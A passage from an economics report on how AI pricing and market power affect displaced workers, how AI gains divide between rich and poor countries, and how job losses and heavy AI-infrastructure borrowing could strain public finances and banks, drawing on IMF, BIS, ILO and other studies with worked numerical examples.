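Athey and Scott Morton call it "double harm" when workers lose because cheap AI replaces them and lose again when the price of AI rises. The table continues the insurance example with invented index numbers.

| Price of AI per claim | Do insurers use AI? | Clerks' wage | Price level | Clerks' real wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 or more | No | 100 | 100 | 100 |
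| $4 | Yes | 80 | 95 | 84 |
| $7 | Yes | 80 | 98 | 82 |

When AI costs 4 dollars, lower insurance prices make up for only part of the clerks' wage cut. If the price of AI rises to 7 dollars, it is still cheaper than clerks, so no insurer rehires them, but insurance becomes more expensive.

The second loss is possible because adoption is all or nothing, so a moderate price increase raises costs without restoring any of the lost jobs. This loss also requires the AI-using sector to make up a large enough share of household spending for its prices to noticeably affect the cost of living.

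Whether the second loss occurs also depends on how the other sector uses labour. When AI becomes more expensive, insurers sell less, and some of their skilled staff move into care. If these workers can do the same work as the former clerks, the real wages of both groups fall. But if care homes need, for example, one nurse for every four assistants, hiring more nurses creates jobs for assistants, and the former clerks may gain from the higher price of AI. Double harm is also less likely if the other sector depends very heavily on unskilled labour.

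Athey and Scott Morton begin with a simpler model, in which both sectors sell at fixed world prices and firms can replace workers gradually. If AI makes the sector that uses it steadily more reliant on skilled staff as its price falls, double harm cannot occur, because a higher price increases demand for the unskilled workers whom cheap AI has harmed. Double harm can occur if very cheap AI also replaces skilled staff, so that the sector again relies relatively heavily on unskilled labour. A higher price then shrinks the sector and reduces demand for unskilled workers.

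The assumption of foreign ownership makes the results worse for the country, because a domestic AI company's profits would count towards national income. Displaced workers would benefit only if some of those profits reached them, for instance through taxes or the company's spending.

The model shows that double harm is possible but does not establish that it is happening. It assumes a single seller, whereas several developers of the most advanced AI now compete. Prices have fallen steeply, though perhaps less than costs.

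### Models in which expensive AI protects workers

In *The Price of Intelligence*, an IMF working paper, Lehr and Restrepo (2025) reach a different conclusion about displaced workers. Restrepo is also a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. In the paper's model, a monopolist sells AI whose output is indistinguishable from a worker's. People doing the same work therefore cannot charge more than the AI company does, and their wages rise when it raises its price.

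The monopolist sets its price, P, by Lerner's rule:

(P − MC) / P = 1 / ε

MC is marginal cost, and ε is the percentage of AI sales the company loses when it raises its price by 1 per cent. The economists simulated an AI that could do the work of each of 525 US occupations at half the current wage. A profit-maximising company would initially charge about 32 per cent more than its cost. As people left an occupation and stopped competing with the AI, this markup would grow to 50 per cent.

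If a worker used to earn 100 and an AI can do the same work at a marginal cost of 50, perfect competition would push the price of the AI, and with it the worker's wage, down to 50. A monopolist would initially charge about 66, so the wage would fall by about a third instead of half, but customers would pay more than under perfect competition.

Lehr and Restrepo nevertheless recommend prices closer to cost. In all 525 occupations, the efficiency gain from cheaper AI clearly outweighed the effect on inequality, partly because low-paid workers do not all live in poor households. The average US cashier, for example, lives in a household at the 42nd percentile of income. A planner who gave equal weight to welfare and stable wages would initially choose a markup of only 7 per cent on AI that replaces the lowest-paid jobs, and none in the long run.

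Competition could achieve much of this reduction. With M identical developers that each choose how much to supply, the model's long-run rule is:

(P − MC) / P = 1 / (3M)

Assuming a price elasticity of demand of 3, a measure of how strongly customers react to prices, a single developer would charge 50 per cent more than its cost, and four competing developers would charge about 9 per cent more. Because the elasticity is assumed, these percentages are illustrations, not estimates of what AI companies charge. The calculation also assumes that the developers do not collude.

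Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, likewise find that monopoly softens the effect on the workers AI replaces. In their model, engineers build the AI. A monopolist produces less AI than competing firms would, so it hires fewer engineers and displaces fewer workers. Replaceable workers' wages fall less and engineers' wages rise less than under competition, but total output is lower.

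In all three models, market power makes the economy as a whole poorer. Their predictions for displaced workers differ because they rest on different assumptions about how employers respond when AI becomes more expensive. An insurer that still gives half its claims to clerks could easily give them more, but one that has closed its claims department would have to recruit and train new staff, and would probably pay the higher price instead. Expensive AI is therefore more likely to protect workers early in adoption, and double harm becomes more plausible once firms have reorganised around the technology.

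### Employers' power over wages

Employers can hold down pay even if they have no power over the prices of their products. They have this power when workers cannot easily move to another job, so that a small pay cut does not drive everyone away. In the standard model:

wage = value of an additional worker's output × η / (1 + η)

Here η is the percentage increase in the number of people willing to work for the firm when it raises pay by 1 per cent. If one more clerk produces 50 dollars' worth of work an hour and η is 4, the firm pays 40 dollars an hour. If clerks have fewer alternatives and η is 2, it pays about 33 dollars.

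In another IMF working paper, Firat and Sever (2024) model employers in markets where workers cannot move freely between firms and sectors. In their model, the gap between workers' pay and the value of their output depends on the firm's share of the labour market. AI could widen this gap if large firms that adopted it drove smaller employers out of business, leaving workers with fewer employers to choose from.

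Better information about workers could also let employers pay less, even if the number of employers stayed the same. For example, software might use applicants' work histories to predict the lowest wage each would accept. An employer could then offer one clerk 34 dollars and another 38, instead of paying both 40. But AI could also help workers compare wages and find other jobs, which would weaken employers' power.

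Firat and Sever's model explains why an employer's size can affect pay, but it is not evidence that AI has increased employers' power. IMF economists found modestly lower wages in the most vulnerable US occupations, but this is not clear evidence either, because the cause could be weaker demand for these workers, greater employer power or both.

Power over wages also makes markups harder to measure, because Díez and colleagues assume that firms buy their inputs in competitive markets. If a firm has an output elasticity of labour of 0.65 and a true markup of 1.2, but pays its staff only 80 per cent of the value of their output, labour's share of revenue is 0.65 × 0.8 / 1.2, or about 43 per cent. An economist who applied the markup formula to the firm's labour costs would get 0.65 / 0.43, or about 1.5, and would attribute to high prices what partly comes from low pay. The error would be smaller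 in their IMF study, which uses the cost of goods sold, including materials, instead of labour costs alone.

### How much researchers have observed

Data on AI cover only parts of the path from a developer's market power to workers' wages. The OECD has found faster markup growth at firms that patent AI, but this does not show what happened to wages at those firms' customers. Published prices show what adopters pay per use, but to calculate the developer's markup, researchers would also need its marginal cost, which depends on how efficiently it runs its chips. Athey and Scott Morton's list of subjects for future research includes how prices at each layer of the supply chain reach final customers.

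The weaker hiring in exposed occupations is at most a sign of the first loss in double harm, which comes from cheap AI. To observe the second, researchers would need a case where AI became more expensive after firms had adopted it. A sudden price increase by one large supplier would be a good test, because they could compare its business customers with similar firms that use another supplier. If the affected firms hired more people for the work AI had been doing, that would support Lehr and Restrepo's account. If they raised their own prices and hired nobody, Athey and Scott Morton's account would look more convincing.

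## How the gains divide between countries

Most countries buy AI from foreign companies. Their gains depend on how much of their work AI can improve, how well their firms and workers can use it, and how much they pay the suppliers.

### Exposure, preparedness and access

The IMF working paper *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) attributes differences between countries to exposure, preparedness and access.

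Exposure is the share of a sector's workers in occupations that score above the median on the AIOE, the index the IMF uses to estimate how many jobs are exposed. In AI-intensive industries such as finance and telecommunications, the share is 85 per cent in the United States and 72 per cent in low-income countries. In non-traded work such as health care, education and construction, it is 67 per cent in the United States and 47 per cent in low-income countries. In other traded industries, mainly farming, mining and manufacturing, it is 43 per cent in the United States and 17 per cent in low-income countries.

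The IMF measures preparedness with its AI Preparedness Index, which covers 174 countries. The index combines four equally weighted parts: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Its data come from official statistics and perception surveys. Singapore scores 0.80, the United States 0.77, China 0.64, Brazil 0.50, India 0.49 and Nigeria 0.34. The index largely measures general development, so a high score does not show that a country's firms use AI well.

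Access means the supply of chips, data centres and data. The economists set it at 1 for countries that can obtain these freely and at 0.5 for those that face restrictions. They then calculate each country's productivity gain from that of a benchmark country:

gain = benchmark gain × (preparedness / benchmark preparedness) × (exposure / benchmark exposure) × access

Cerutti and colleagues assume that a country's productivity gain from AI in the non-traded sector is proportional to its preparedness and its exposure. Low-income countries score 0.35 for preparedness, against 0.77 for the United States, and 0.47 for exposure, against 0.67. These are ratios of about 0.45 and 0.70. If AI raises American productivity in the sector by 4 per cent, low-income countries with full access gain 4 × 0.45 × 0.70, or about 1.3 per cent. They would gain 2.8 per cent if only their preparedness rose to the American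 level, and 1.8 per cent if only their exposure did. Cerutti and colleagues do not estimate the proportional relationship from data, so the importance of preparedness is partly built into their results.

### Output gains by country group

The economists put these productivity gains into the IMF's model of the world economy, which also covers trade, investment, and monetary and fiscal policy. AI raises US productivity over ten years by 4.3 per cent in the high scenario and 1.5 per cent in the low one. Published estimates range more widely. Acemoglu expects about 0.7 per cent over a decade, while the median estimate of Aghion and Bunel is 6.8 per cent.

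The table shows how much higher output would be after ten years than without AI, in per cent, if every country had full access.

| Country group | High scenario | Low scenario |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| European Union and Switzerland | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| China | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Emerging markets in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and elsewhere | 3.2 | 1.1 |
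| Emerging markets in Asia, and Russia and others | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Low-income countries | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Rest of the world | 2.2 | 0.7 |

(The paper's introduction gives slightly higher US figures, 5.6 and 1.9 per cent.)

Cerutti and colleagues state in their abstract that advanced economies could gain more than twice as much as low-income countries. The United States does gain more than twice as much as the "rest of the world", a group of mainly low-income countries, but it gains exactly twice as much as the low-income group itself, which consists of eight countries, including Bangladesh and Nigeria. The European group gains about 1.6 times as much as the low-income group.

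The gap of 2.7 percentage points between the United States and the low-income group amounts to less than 0.3 points of growth a year. A poor country that would otherwise grow 2 points a year faster than the United States would still catch up, but slightly more slowly. In the model, AI therefore slows convergence, and it widens the income gap only for countries that would not otherwise be catching up.

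Restricted access to AI widens the gap. When Cerutti and colleagues halve access for low-income countries and all emerging markets except China, output gains in these groups fall by about 1 percentage point on average, and the United States gains more than three times as much as low-income countries. Better preparedness narrows the gap, but advanced economies still gain more. In one scenario, each poorer group's preparedness score rises to that of its best-prepared member. Emerging Asia's score, for example, rises from 0.50 to Malaysia's 0.63, which increases the region's productivity gain by about a quarter.

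The estimated gains for manufacturing countries may be too low. The exposure measure counts workers, and the economists acknowledge that factories could benefit more than it indicates if AI improves robots and other machines. This matters most for China, whose large manufacturing sector lowers its measured exposure.

### What people's use of AI is worth

In *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an IMF working paper from July, Fan and Nguyen (2026) start from what people already do with AI. They use five samples from January 2025 to February 2026, each with about a million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic matches each conversation to a work task, and the last three samples also identify the user's country.

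Their first measure, the labour cost equivalent, is what it would cost to pay people for the time AI saves:

labour cost equivalent = number of conversations × hours saved per conversation × hourly wage

Modifying existing software, for example, accounts for 4.3 per cent of conversations. Fan and Nguyen estimate that people have about 800 million conversations a week with all AI products, so about 34 million are about this task. Each conversation saves 3.24 hours. At an American programmer's wage of about 51 dollars an hour, the time saved is worth 5.6 billion dollars a week, or 293 billion a year.

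The gains across all tasks in 86 countries, valued at each country's own wages, total 2.7 trillion dollars a year, or 3.4 per cent of the countries' combined GDP. They equal 4.2 per cent of GDP in high-income countries, about 0.6 per cent in middle-income countries and 0.1 per cent in low-income countries. High-income countries account for 96 per cent of the total.

The 2.7 trillion dollars is not an addition to GDP, because an employee who finishes a report two hours early may go home or wait for the next task instead of doing more work. The figure also excludes what users pay for AI and does not show whether workers, employers or customers benefit.

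The second measure, the AI concentration index (ACI), shows whether the time savings go mainly to well-paid occupations. It measures concentration across occupations and not across firms. A country with 50 competing AI suppliers could have an index near 1 if only its professionals used AI, and a country with a single supplier could have a much lower one. The formula is:

ACI = (2 / μ) × sum over all occupations of g × (R − ½) × e

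Here g is an occupation's share of the time saved, e is its share of employment, and μ is the sum of g × e. R is the occupation's position on the country's pay ladder, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The index can range from −1 to 1.

Suppose 80 per cent of workers are farm workers and 20 per cent are better-paid professionals. Each group's position is the midpoint of its section of the ladder, 0.4 for farm workers and 0.9 for professionals. If professionals receive 90 per cent of the time savings, μ is 0.26 and the index is (2 / 0.26) × (0.072 − 0.008), or about 0.49. If they receive all of the savings, the index is 0.80.

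In high-income countries the index averages 0.4 to 0.5. It is close to 1.0 in many developing economies, including Tanzania (0.98), though India (0.84) and Kenya (0.78) are lower. Part of this difference comes from the mix of jobs. If professionals in the example were only 5 per cent of workers and still received all the savings, the index would be 0.95 instead of 0.80, even though AI use would be no more exclusive to professionals.

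The formula also counts employment twice, once in g × e and again through the pay ladder. If time savings in the example followed employment, 80 to 20, the index would be −0.14, although Fan and Nguyen describe zero as neutral. The effect on their American result is small, since a standard concentration index calculated from the same data would be about 0.44, compared with their 0.49.

### What one company's data can show

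Claude's users are not representative of AI users worldwide. Anthropic does not operate in China, and software engineers have historically been overrepresented among Claude's users. The data cover conversations on the Claude website but not the systems that businesses build on Anthropic's models.

To estimate the world total, Fan and Nguyen assume that Claude has 200 million conversations a week and a quarter of the professional market. Other plausible assumptions give totals from 1.6 to 6.1 trillion dollars. Fan and Nguyen estimate growth from visits to Claude's website. If Claude doubled its traffic by attracting users from ChatGPT, their method would show a doubling of all AI use. The reported rise from 1.2 trillion dollars in August 2025 to 2.7 trillion in February 2026 may therefore be too steep.

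Claude itself estimates the hours saved. Anthropic (2026) produces such measures by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts. Fan and Nguyen recalculated the total with the ends of the published confidence intervals and got 2.5 to 2.9 trillion dollars. This range accounts for random error, but not for any general tendency of Claude to overrate its own usefulness. Some conversations may also save no paid time. If the classifier matches a student's homework session to a teacher's task of assisting with coursework, the session counts as 2.5 hours of a teacher's pay.

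Privacy rules affect the data for small and poor countries most. Anthropic does not publish a task for a country if too few conversations there concern it. As a result, 29 per cent of conversations in the country data have no task listed, compared with less than 3 per cent in the global data. If 60 of a country's 300 conversations concern one programming task and the rest are spread over a hundred others, only the programming task may appear in the data. In 20 of the 81 countries present in all three samples, every remaining conversation belonged to a single occupational group. An index near 1.0 may therefore partly reflect missing data.

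These weaknesses matter less for the broad difference between rich and poor countries, because plausible errors would not reverse a gap as wide as that between 4.2 and 0.1 per cent of GDP. The company's data are also useful for tracking change. The index fell in 32 of 108 countries between August and November 2025, and in 53 of 110 over the next three months, as use spread from software into education, sales and office work.

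Fan and Nguyen found that it fell faster where English is an official language, perhaps because AI models learn more about local laws and business practices from English documents. The effect is statistically significant but small, at about 0.004 points per quarter. At that rate, the effect would take about 30 years to close a half-point gap.

### Why disruption may reach poorer countries first

AI cannot help a worker who has no computer or internet connection. *Buffer or Bottleneck?* (Gmyrek, Winkler and Garganta, 2024), a joint study by the ILO and the World Bank, examined this problem in Latin America and the Caribbean. According to the World Bank's *Generative AI and Jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean*, the study found that generative AI could affect 26 to 38 per cent of the region's jobs, make workers more productive in 8 to 14 per cent, and fully automate 2 to 5 per cent.

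Up to half of the jobs that could become more productive with AI, about 17 million, lack the digital access needed to use it. If half lack that access, the share of jobs that can benefit falls to between 4 and 7 per cent, not far above the share at risk of automation.

Gmyrek and colleagues extended the analysis to other regions in *Disruption without Dividend?*, a 2026 ILO paper. In Mali, 12 per cent of workers have jobs exposed to generative AI, but only a tenth of them, or 1.2 per cent of all workers, have internet access. Nearly all shop assistants in Poland are online, compared with 4.3 per cent in Guinea-Bissau. Clerks and others whose jobs AI could automate are usually online even in poor countries. The researchers conclude that AI may displace these workers before it helps others.

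They also warn of a "white-collar bypass", in which poorer countries may never create clerical jobs in large numbers because AI does the work first. In today's rich countries, those jobs gave many people, especially women, a route into secure employment.

The argument depends more on who can use AI than on whether replacing a worker saves money. If a clerk processes a claim for 3 dollars and an AI system does it for 4, switching to AI would raise the insurer's costs. For some time, low wages may therefore protect clerks who serve local customers, though falling AI prices weaken that protection.

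Workers who serve foreign customers have less protection, because the customer decides whether to use AI instead. An American company can replace a call centre in the Philippines with AI even if the Philippine internet is poor. Houngbo notes in the ILO report that such outsourcing has given educated young people formal jobs in several countries. If disruption does come before productivity gains, it is most likely to start in exported office services.

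### Where the profits go

Owners of AI companies can profit from work in countries where they employ nobody. Suppose an insurer in a poorer country replaces a clerk who costs 10 dollars per claim with a foreign AI system, and the clerk finds other work worth 8 dollars in the same time. If the system costs 4 dollars per claim, the country gains 4 dollars, because the insurer saves 6 and the clerk's new work is worth 2 less. If the system costs 9 dollars, the insurer saves only 1 dollar and the country loses 1. The extra 5 dollars go to the AI company and its suppliers.

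GDP figures can hide part of this transfer. If a foreign AI company's local subsidiary adds 100 million dollars to output, and 30 million of that is profit for the parent, GDP rises by the full 100 million, but national income rises by only the 70 million that stays in the country.

Profits go to a company's shareholders, wherever its head office is. Much of the income from American AI companies goes to American shareholders, but a Norwegian or Singaporean fund that owns the shares also benefits. Countries whose savers hold few foreign shares receive almost none of this income. Part of the companies' revenue goes to chip suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

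The model of Cerutti and colleagues has no foreign ownership, so it leaves out these flows and probably understates the income gap if a few companies earn large profits abroad. It also assumes a markup of 25 per cent on AI-intensive products sold at home but no more than 5 per cent on imported ones. The economists report that their results hold under other markups in that sector.

In the ILO report, Houngbo writes that poorer countries contribute to AI mostly by labeling data and moderating content, sometimes under precarious conditions, while richer countries design the models and own the platforms. The few leading developers are mainly American and Chinese, so this division of work reinforces the flow of profits to the United States and China.

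### How automation can bring production back to rich countries

Companies move work abroad mainly to save on wages, and they save less when the work needs fewer people. Suppose an American company spends 12 dollars to answer a customer call at home and 5 dollars abroad, including 1 dollar for managing the work at a distance. Moving the call abroad saves 7 dollars. If AI then handles nine calls in ten at 1 dollar each, only the remaining tenth need a person, and moving those abroad saves an average of just 70 cents across all calls.

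| | At home | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $12.00 | $5.00 |
| With AI | $2.20 | $2.40 |

The company now saves 20 cents per call by bringing the work home, which economists call reshoring, although foreign wages are still a third of American ones. Only a tenth of the calls create work for people, so the rich country regains the production but few of the jobs.

Investment may also shift towards advanced countries. In *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, Alonso and colleagues model robots that replace workers. According to a summary by Macro Hive, a financial research firm, the technology favours advanced countries and draws capital away from developing ones, whose GDP falls temporarily. Cerutti and colleagues add that the loss is most likely when robots replace unskilled labour, the main thing many poor countries offer investors.

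Exchange rates could add to the pressure on poorer countries. In the model of Cerutti and colleagues, AI raises the productivity of non-traded services, such as health care, more in rich countries than in poorer ones. These services become cheaper in rich countries, so those countries' currencies lose value in real terms (after allowing for price differences) and their exports become more competitive. Both the depreciation and the improvement in their trade balances are moderate.

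All of these results come from models, and there is little sign yet of large-scale reshoring. The ILO found in July 2026 that employment in highly exposed occupations was still growing across South-East Asia, which includes the Philippine outsourcing industry. Advertisements for exposed jobs have fallen in South Asia, which is a warning sign, but the decline does not show whether the work moved to rich countries, was taken over by software or disappeared. To find out, researchers would need to follow individual outsourcing contracts after they end.

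### Temporary divergence and the chance to catch up

*AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, an IMF working paper (Che, Xin and Yoshida, August 2026), models what happens when countries adopt AI at different times. Better-prepared advanced economies adopt early and immediately grow faster. Emerging and developing economies adopt later, and at first their cost of capital rises, which discourages investment and can slow growth before they begin to use AI. For example, a factory owner who expects a return of 7 per cent would invest if loans cost 6 per cent but not if they cost 8.

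The divergence is temporary in their model because the later countries eventually adopt AI too, but it may last a long time. If AI raises income by 5 per cent and one country adopts it ten years after another, the late adopter eventually catches up, but it has missed 5 per cent of its income in each of those ten years, or half a year's income in total. Che and colleagues find that reforms that raise productivity and education bring adoption forward and increase its gains.

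This does not contradict the results of Cerutti and colleagues, who look ten years ahead and hold each country's preparedness fixed. The gap they find could be the middle of a temporary divergence or the start of a permanent one. History is a reason for caution about assuming it will be temporary. The United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) points out that there was almost no income gap between regions before the Industrial Revolution. Many countries have still not closed the gap that followed.

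Cheap models are the strongest reason to expect poorer countries to catch up faster this time. Cerutti and colleagues saw a "glimmer of optimism" in DeepSeek's low training costs. Since then, prices have continued to fall, and free open-weight models have stayed only months behind the leading models. A hospital in Senegal can run such a model without building a data centre or paying a licence fee.

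Cerutti and colleagues compare this opportunity with M-Pesa, the Kenyan service that let people send and save money by mobile phone. Kenya did not need to build bank branches first. AI could likewise give people basic legal or medical advice where lawyers and doctors are scarce. The comparison is weaker for work inside firms. M-Pesa users needed only a simple phone, but an insurer that wants AI to process claims also needs digital records and staff who can spot mistakes.

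Imam and Temple (2026) argue in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* that economies below a certain threshold of human capital struggle to absorb new technology, so access alone may not help them catch up. They recommend that AI policy for these countries also lower the cost of learning and using the technology.

Skills differ considerably even within Asia. According to TechNode Global, the Asian Development Bank scores the region's developing economies at an average of 0.13 for human capital and labour market readiness, and its advanced economies at 0.17.

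Cheap models would overcome the skills barrier if they could teach people to use them. A system that explains a task aloud in Wolof or Khmer on an ordinary phone requires much less schooling than one that needs a well-written English prompt. If such systems work, AI use in low-income countries should spread beyond professionals to shopkeepers, farmers and drivers. If AI use stays among professionals while prices keep falling, skills and infrastructure are probably a greater barrier than cost.

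## How job losses, concentration and financial stress could reinforce one another

A clerk who loses a job to AI pays less tax, spends less in local shops and may miss a loan repayment. If this happens to many clerks at once, the losses spread to the government, other employers and the banks, which may then cut back. The IMF explored how such a chain might develop in a scenario exercise at its December 2025 workshop. Barhoumi and colleagues describe the exercise in their April 2026 note.

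### The IMF's scenario exercise

The 30 or so IMF staff and 15 outside experts worked in six small groups. The outsiders came from the US Federal Reserve Board, Google DeepMind, several universities, and research institutes such as RAND and the Peterson Institute. The published list of institutions includes no trade union or commercial bank, although the groups discussed job losses and loan defaults.

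Each group received one of two scenarios and a few subjects, such as public finances or financial stability. In the first session, it considered what would happen over the next five years if governments changed nothing. In the second, it discussed how governments might respond.

Both scenarios assume that AI reaches the level of human experts within five years. By the early 2030s, with the help of robots, it can technically perform most cognitive and physical tasks. This timetable follows the projections of the heads of leading AI companies, and Barhoumi and colleagues acknowledge that it is significantly faster than the median economic forecast. Participants took the timetable as given, so the exercise is not evidence that AI will progress this quickly. The scenarios differ only in how quickly firms and countries adopt AI.

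| | Baseline diffusion | Runaway diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Slow and uneven because of regulation, public resistance and poor infrastructure | Fast in most sectors, with few restrictions |
| Job losses | Younger workers at most risk, older ones better protected | Large and early, in services and industry |
| Public finances | Gradual but persistent pressure | Pressure may build faster than governments can adapt |
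| Financial stress | Investors lose faith in AI in 2027 | Households that have lost income default on loans |
| AI suppliers | A concentrated market for core AI services | A few large firms with great economic power |

The name "baseline" is misleading because economists normally use it for the path they consider most likely. The IMF note gives neither scenario a probability and states that there is no single baseline AI future. It describes what could happen but does not estimate the size of the effects.

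The speed of AI adoption affects how many workers are dismissed, because some leave their jobs anyway. If 10 per cent of clerks retire or move on each year, employers can halve their clerical staff in about seven years by not replacing them (0.9⁷ = 0.48). To halve it in two years, employers would also have to dismiss 31 per cent of the original staff, because normal departures would account for only 19 per cent.

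### From lost wages to lost tax revenue

Most governments tax wages more heavily than profits, so a shift of income from workers to owners of capital can reduce revenue even in a growing economy. The table uses invented tax rates of 30 per cent on labour income and 15 per cent on capital income. It assumes that AI raises output by 10 per cent and lowers labour's share of income from 60 to 50 per cent.

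| | Before AI | After AI, all profits taxed at home | After AI, some profits taxed abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Labour income | 60 | 55 | 55 |
| Capital income taxed at home | 40 | 55 | 40 |
| Tax revenue | 24 | 24.75 | 22.5 |

If all profits stay in the country, total revenue rises by 0.75 but falls from 24 to 22.5 per cent of output. The budget is worse off if unemployment benefits rise by more than 0.75. If a foreign AI company earns 15 of the capital income and pays its tax elsewhere, total revenue falls. Workshop participants therefore thought the problem would be most acute in countries that mainly buy AI services. They expected higher corporate taxes to make up only part of the loss, because companies can move capital and profits abroad.

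Georgieva similarly warned in Bangkok in October 2026 that technology risks tilting the economy towards capital and away from labour, The Irish Times reported. The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on AI reducing labour's share of income, and most of the fall in that share so far came before generative AI. Barhoumi and colleagues cite no country where AI has already reduced revenue from labour taxes.

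### From households to banks

In the runaway scenario, job losses raise defaults, and banks that lend heavily to consumers suffer most. A bank's loss is:

loss = amount lent × share of loans in default × share of each loan the bank cannot recover

Suppose a bank has lent households 100 billion dollars, and the share in default rises from 2 to 7 per cent. If it recovers 40 per cent of each bad loan, it loses an extra 3 billion dollars (100 × 0.05 × 0.6). A bank with 10 billion dollars of capital would survive, but it might cut lending to rebuild its reserves. Firms that could not borrow would then hire fewer people, and more households would fall behind on their loans.

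Some banks have little capacity to absorb a severe shock. In the IMF's latest stress test, banks with 22 per cent of global banking assets ended up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, report this result from the IMF's October 2026 *Global Financial Stability Report*. They do not present the scenario as a wave of AI job losses, so the test does not show how likely AI is to harm banks.

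The first link in the chain, mass displacement of workers, is the weakest because it has not happened. The BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026), a chapter of its annual report, finds that disruptive job losses "have yet to occur at scale". US industries more exposed to AI have had faster productivity growth and slower employment growth than others, which could be an early sign. So far, the damage falls mainly on young people looking for a first job. Few of them have mortgages, so weak hiring probably harms banks much less than dismissing experienced staff would.

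### When displaced workers stop buying

Higher profits may not make up for the fall in spending when workers lose income. If workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and shareholders spend 40, moving 10 dollars from workers to shareholders cuts consumption by 5 dollars. Shareholders may invest those 5 dollars in more data centres, which keeps total demand up for a time. But the data centres pay off only if customers eventually buy what they help to produce.

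The BIS chapter models this problem, which it calls a "demand bottleneck". The model has two classes, workers and capital owners, and firms invest in automation only if they expect enough customers. Growth first rises above its usual 2 per cent a year as AI takes over tasks. It later falls below 2 per cent, because each displaced worker is also a lost consumer and further automation stops being profitable.

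This is one of four outcomes in the simulation. In the others, AI changes little, raises growth by a fixed amount, or sets off ever faster growth while labour's share of income falls towards zero. The result depends on how far AI profits rely on consumer spending, and the BIS describes that as uncertain. IMF workshop participants also expected job losses to weaken consumption but thought higher investment could offset this. They therefore could not say whether prices would rise or fall.

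### Heavy borrowing for data centres

An investment bust could harm the economy even if AI had displaced no workers. According to the BIS, the five largest hyperscalers will spend more than 1 trillion dollars on AI infrastructure in 2025 and 2026 together. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) explain in *Financing the AI boom* that these companies used to pay for investment out of their own cash flow and had less debt than other firms. Their investment plans are now too large for their cash flow to cover.

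Georgieva wrote in October 2026 that hyperscalers' share of new investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider relatively safe, had risen from less than 1 per cent to 10 per cent in two years. Investors' overall exposure is smaller because they also hold bonds issued earlier, but it grows every year that borrowing continues at this rate. If new bonds equal 15 per cent of the existing stock, for example, a 10 per cent share of them equals 1.5 per cent of that stock.

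Some of the borrowing does not appear in the hyperscalers' accounts. A separate company may borrow to build a data centre, lease it to a hyperscaler and repay the loan from the rent. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, a BIS study from March 2026, calls this "shadow borrowing". The lenders are often insurers or private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies, and banks provide the separate companies with funding lines. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* that the European Central Bank (ECB) counts more than 4 trillion dollars of AI commitments outside the large technology companies' books.

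Hyperscalers' data-centre leases often contain exit clauses, which limit the hyperscaler's risk but increase the lender's. If a hyperscaler leaves five years into a fifteen-year loan, repayment depends on finding another tenant for a data centre with ageing chips.

### Circular deals

In a circular deal, a cloud company or chipmaker invests in an AI developer, which commits to buying computing capacity or chips from the investor. Suppose a cloud company buys a $10 billion stake in a developer that promises to rent $15 billion of capacity, and borrows $8 billion to build the data centre. If the developer's sales disappoint, the stake might fall in value to $2 billion, and the developer might pay only $6 billion in rent. The cloud company then loses $8 billion on the stake and $9 billion in expected revenue, and it still owes $8 billion.

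The IMF calls this "wrong-way risk", because the investment loses value when the revenue connected with it falls. Vamvakidis and Wu report that IMF staff reviewed 14 such transactions since 2023. They involved about 300 billion dollars of equity and 650 billion of debt, in exchange for 1.4 trillion dollars of future revenue commitments. Even if the developers and other recipients could spend all 950 billion on those commitments, they would need at least another 450 billion from customers or new investors.

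The risk is also concentrated in a handful of the firms that receive the money. Stan (2026) reports in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* that these firms hold most of the financing and have made most of the revenue promises. The failure of one could therefore hurt several investors at once.

A circular deal can still be sound if the developer's own customers pay enough to cover its commitments. But the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that circular financing makes the underlying demand for AI difficult to gauge. For example, part of the rapid growth in cloud spending comes from developers spending their investors' money.

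The prospect of a concentrated market may itself encourage too much borrowing. Suppose four developers each spend 20 billion dollars for a one-in-four chance of dominating a market worth 100 billion. Each gamble is reasonable because the chance is worth 25 billion. The industry spends 80 billion in total and gains 20 billion. But if the market is worth only 50 billion, the industry loses 30 billion, and lenders bear part of the loss. A model by the BIS economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul works similarly, and PYMNTS quotes its conclusion: "The larger the boom, the deeper the eventual bust."

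### How serious the financial warnings are

The warnings became more urgent during 2026. In January Aldasoro and colleagues judged that risks to the economy and financial stability "appear moderate". In April the IMF thought a slowdown in AI investment would have only a modest effect on financial stability. By October it ranked an AI-driven market correction among the three main risks to financial markets, alongside rising government bond yields and cyberattacks. 耿 and 刘 (2026), writing for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险*, report that the IMF said these risks need not threaten financial stability by themselves but could if weaknesses such as high debt amplified them.

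Past investment booms give some idea of the possible damage. Aldasoro and colleagues found that annual economic growth slowed by more than 1 percentage point on average after earlier booms ended. US spending on data centres and IT factories was about 1 per cent of GDP in mid-2025, half the rise in IT investment during the 1990s dot-com boom. The smaller size is only partly reassuring, because AI spending has since grown, and the dot-com boom led to the sharpest slowdown in the study's sample despite being small relative to GDP.

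A fall in share prices could spread the losses further. Large AI firms made up 30 to 40 per cent of stock market value in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands at the end of 2025, according to Frost and colleagues. If households own shares worth twice their annual income and spend 3 cents less for every dollar they lose, a 30 per cent fall in prices cuts their spending by 1.8 per cent of income (2 × 0.3 × 0.03). Foreign investors would lose money too, and Georgieva warns that in a severe scenario the losses could spread around the world.

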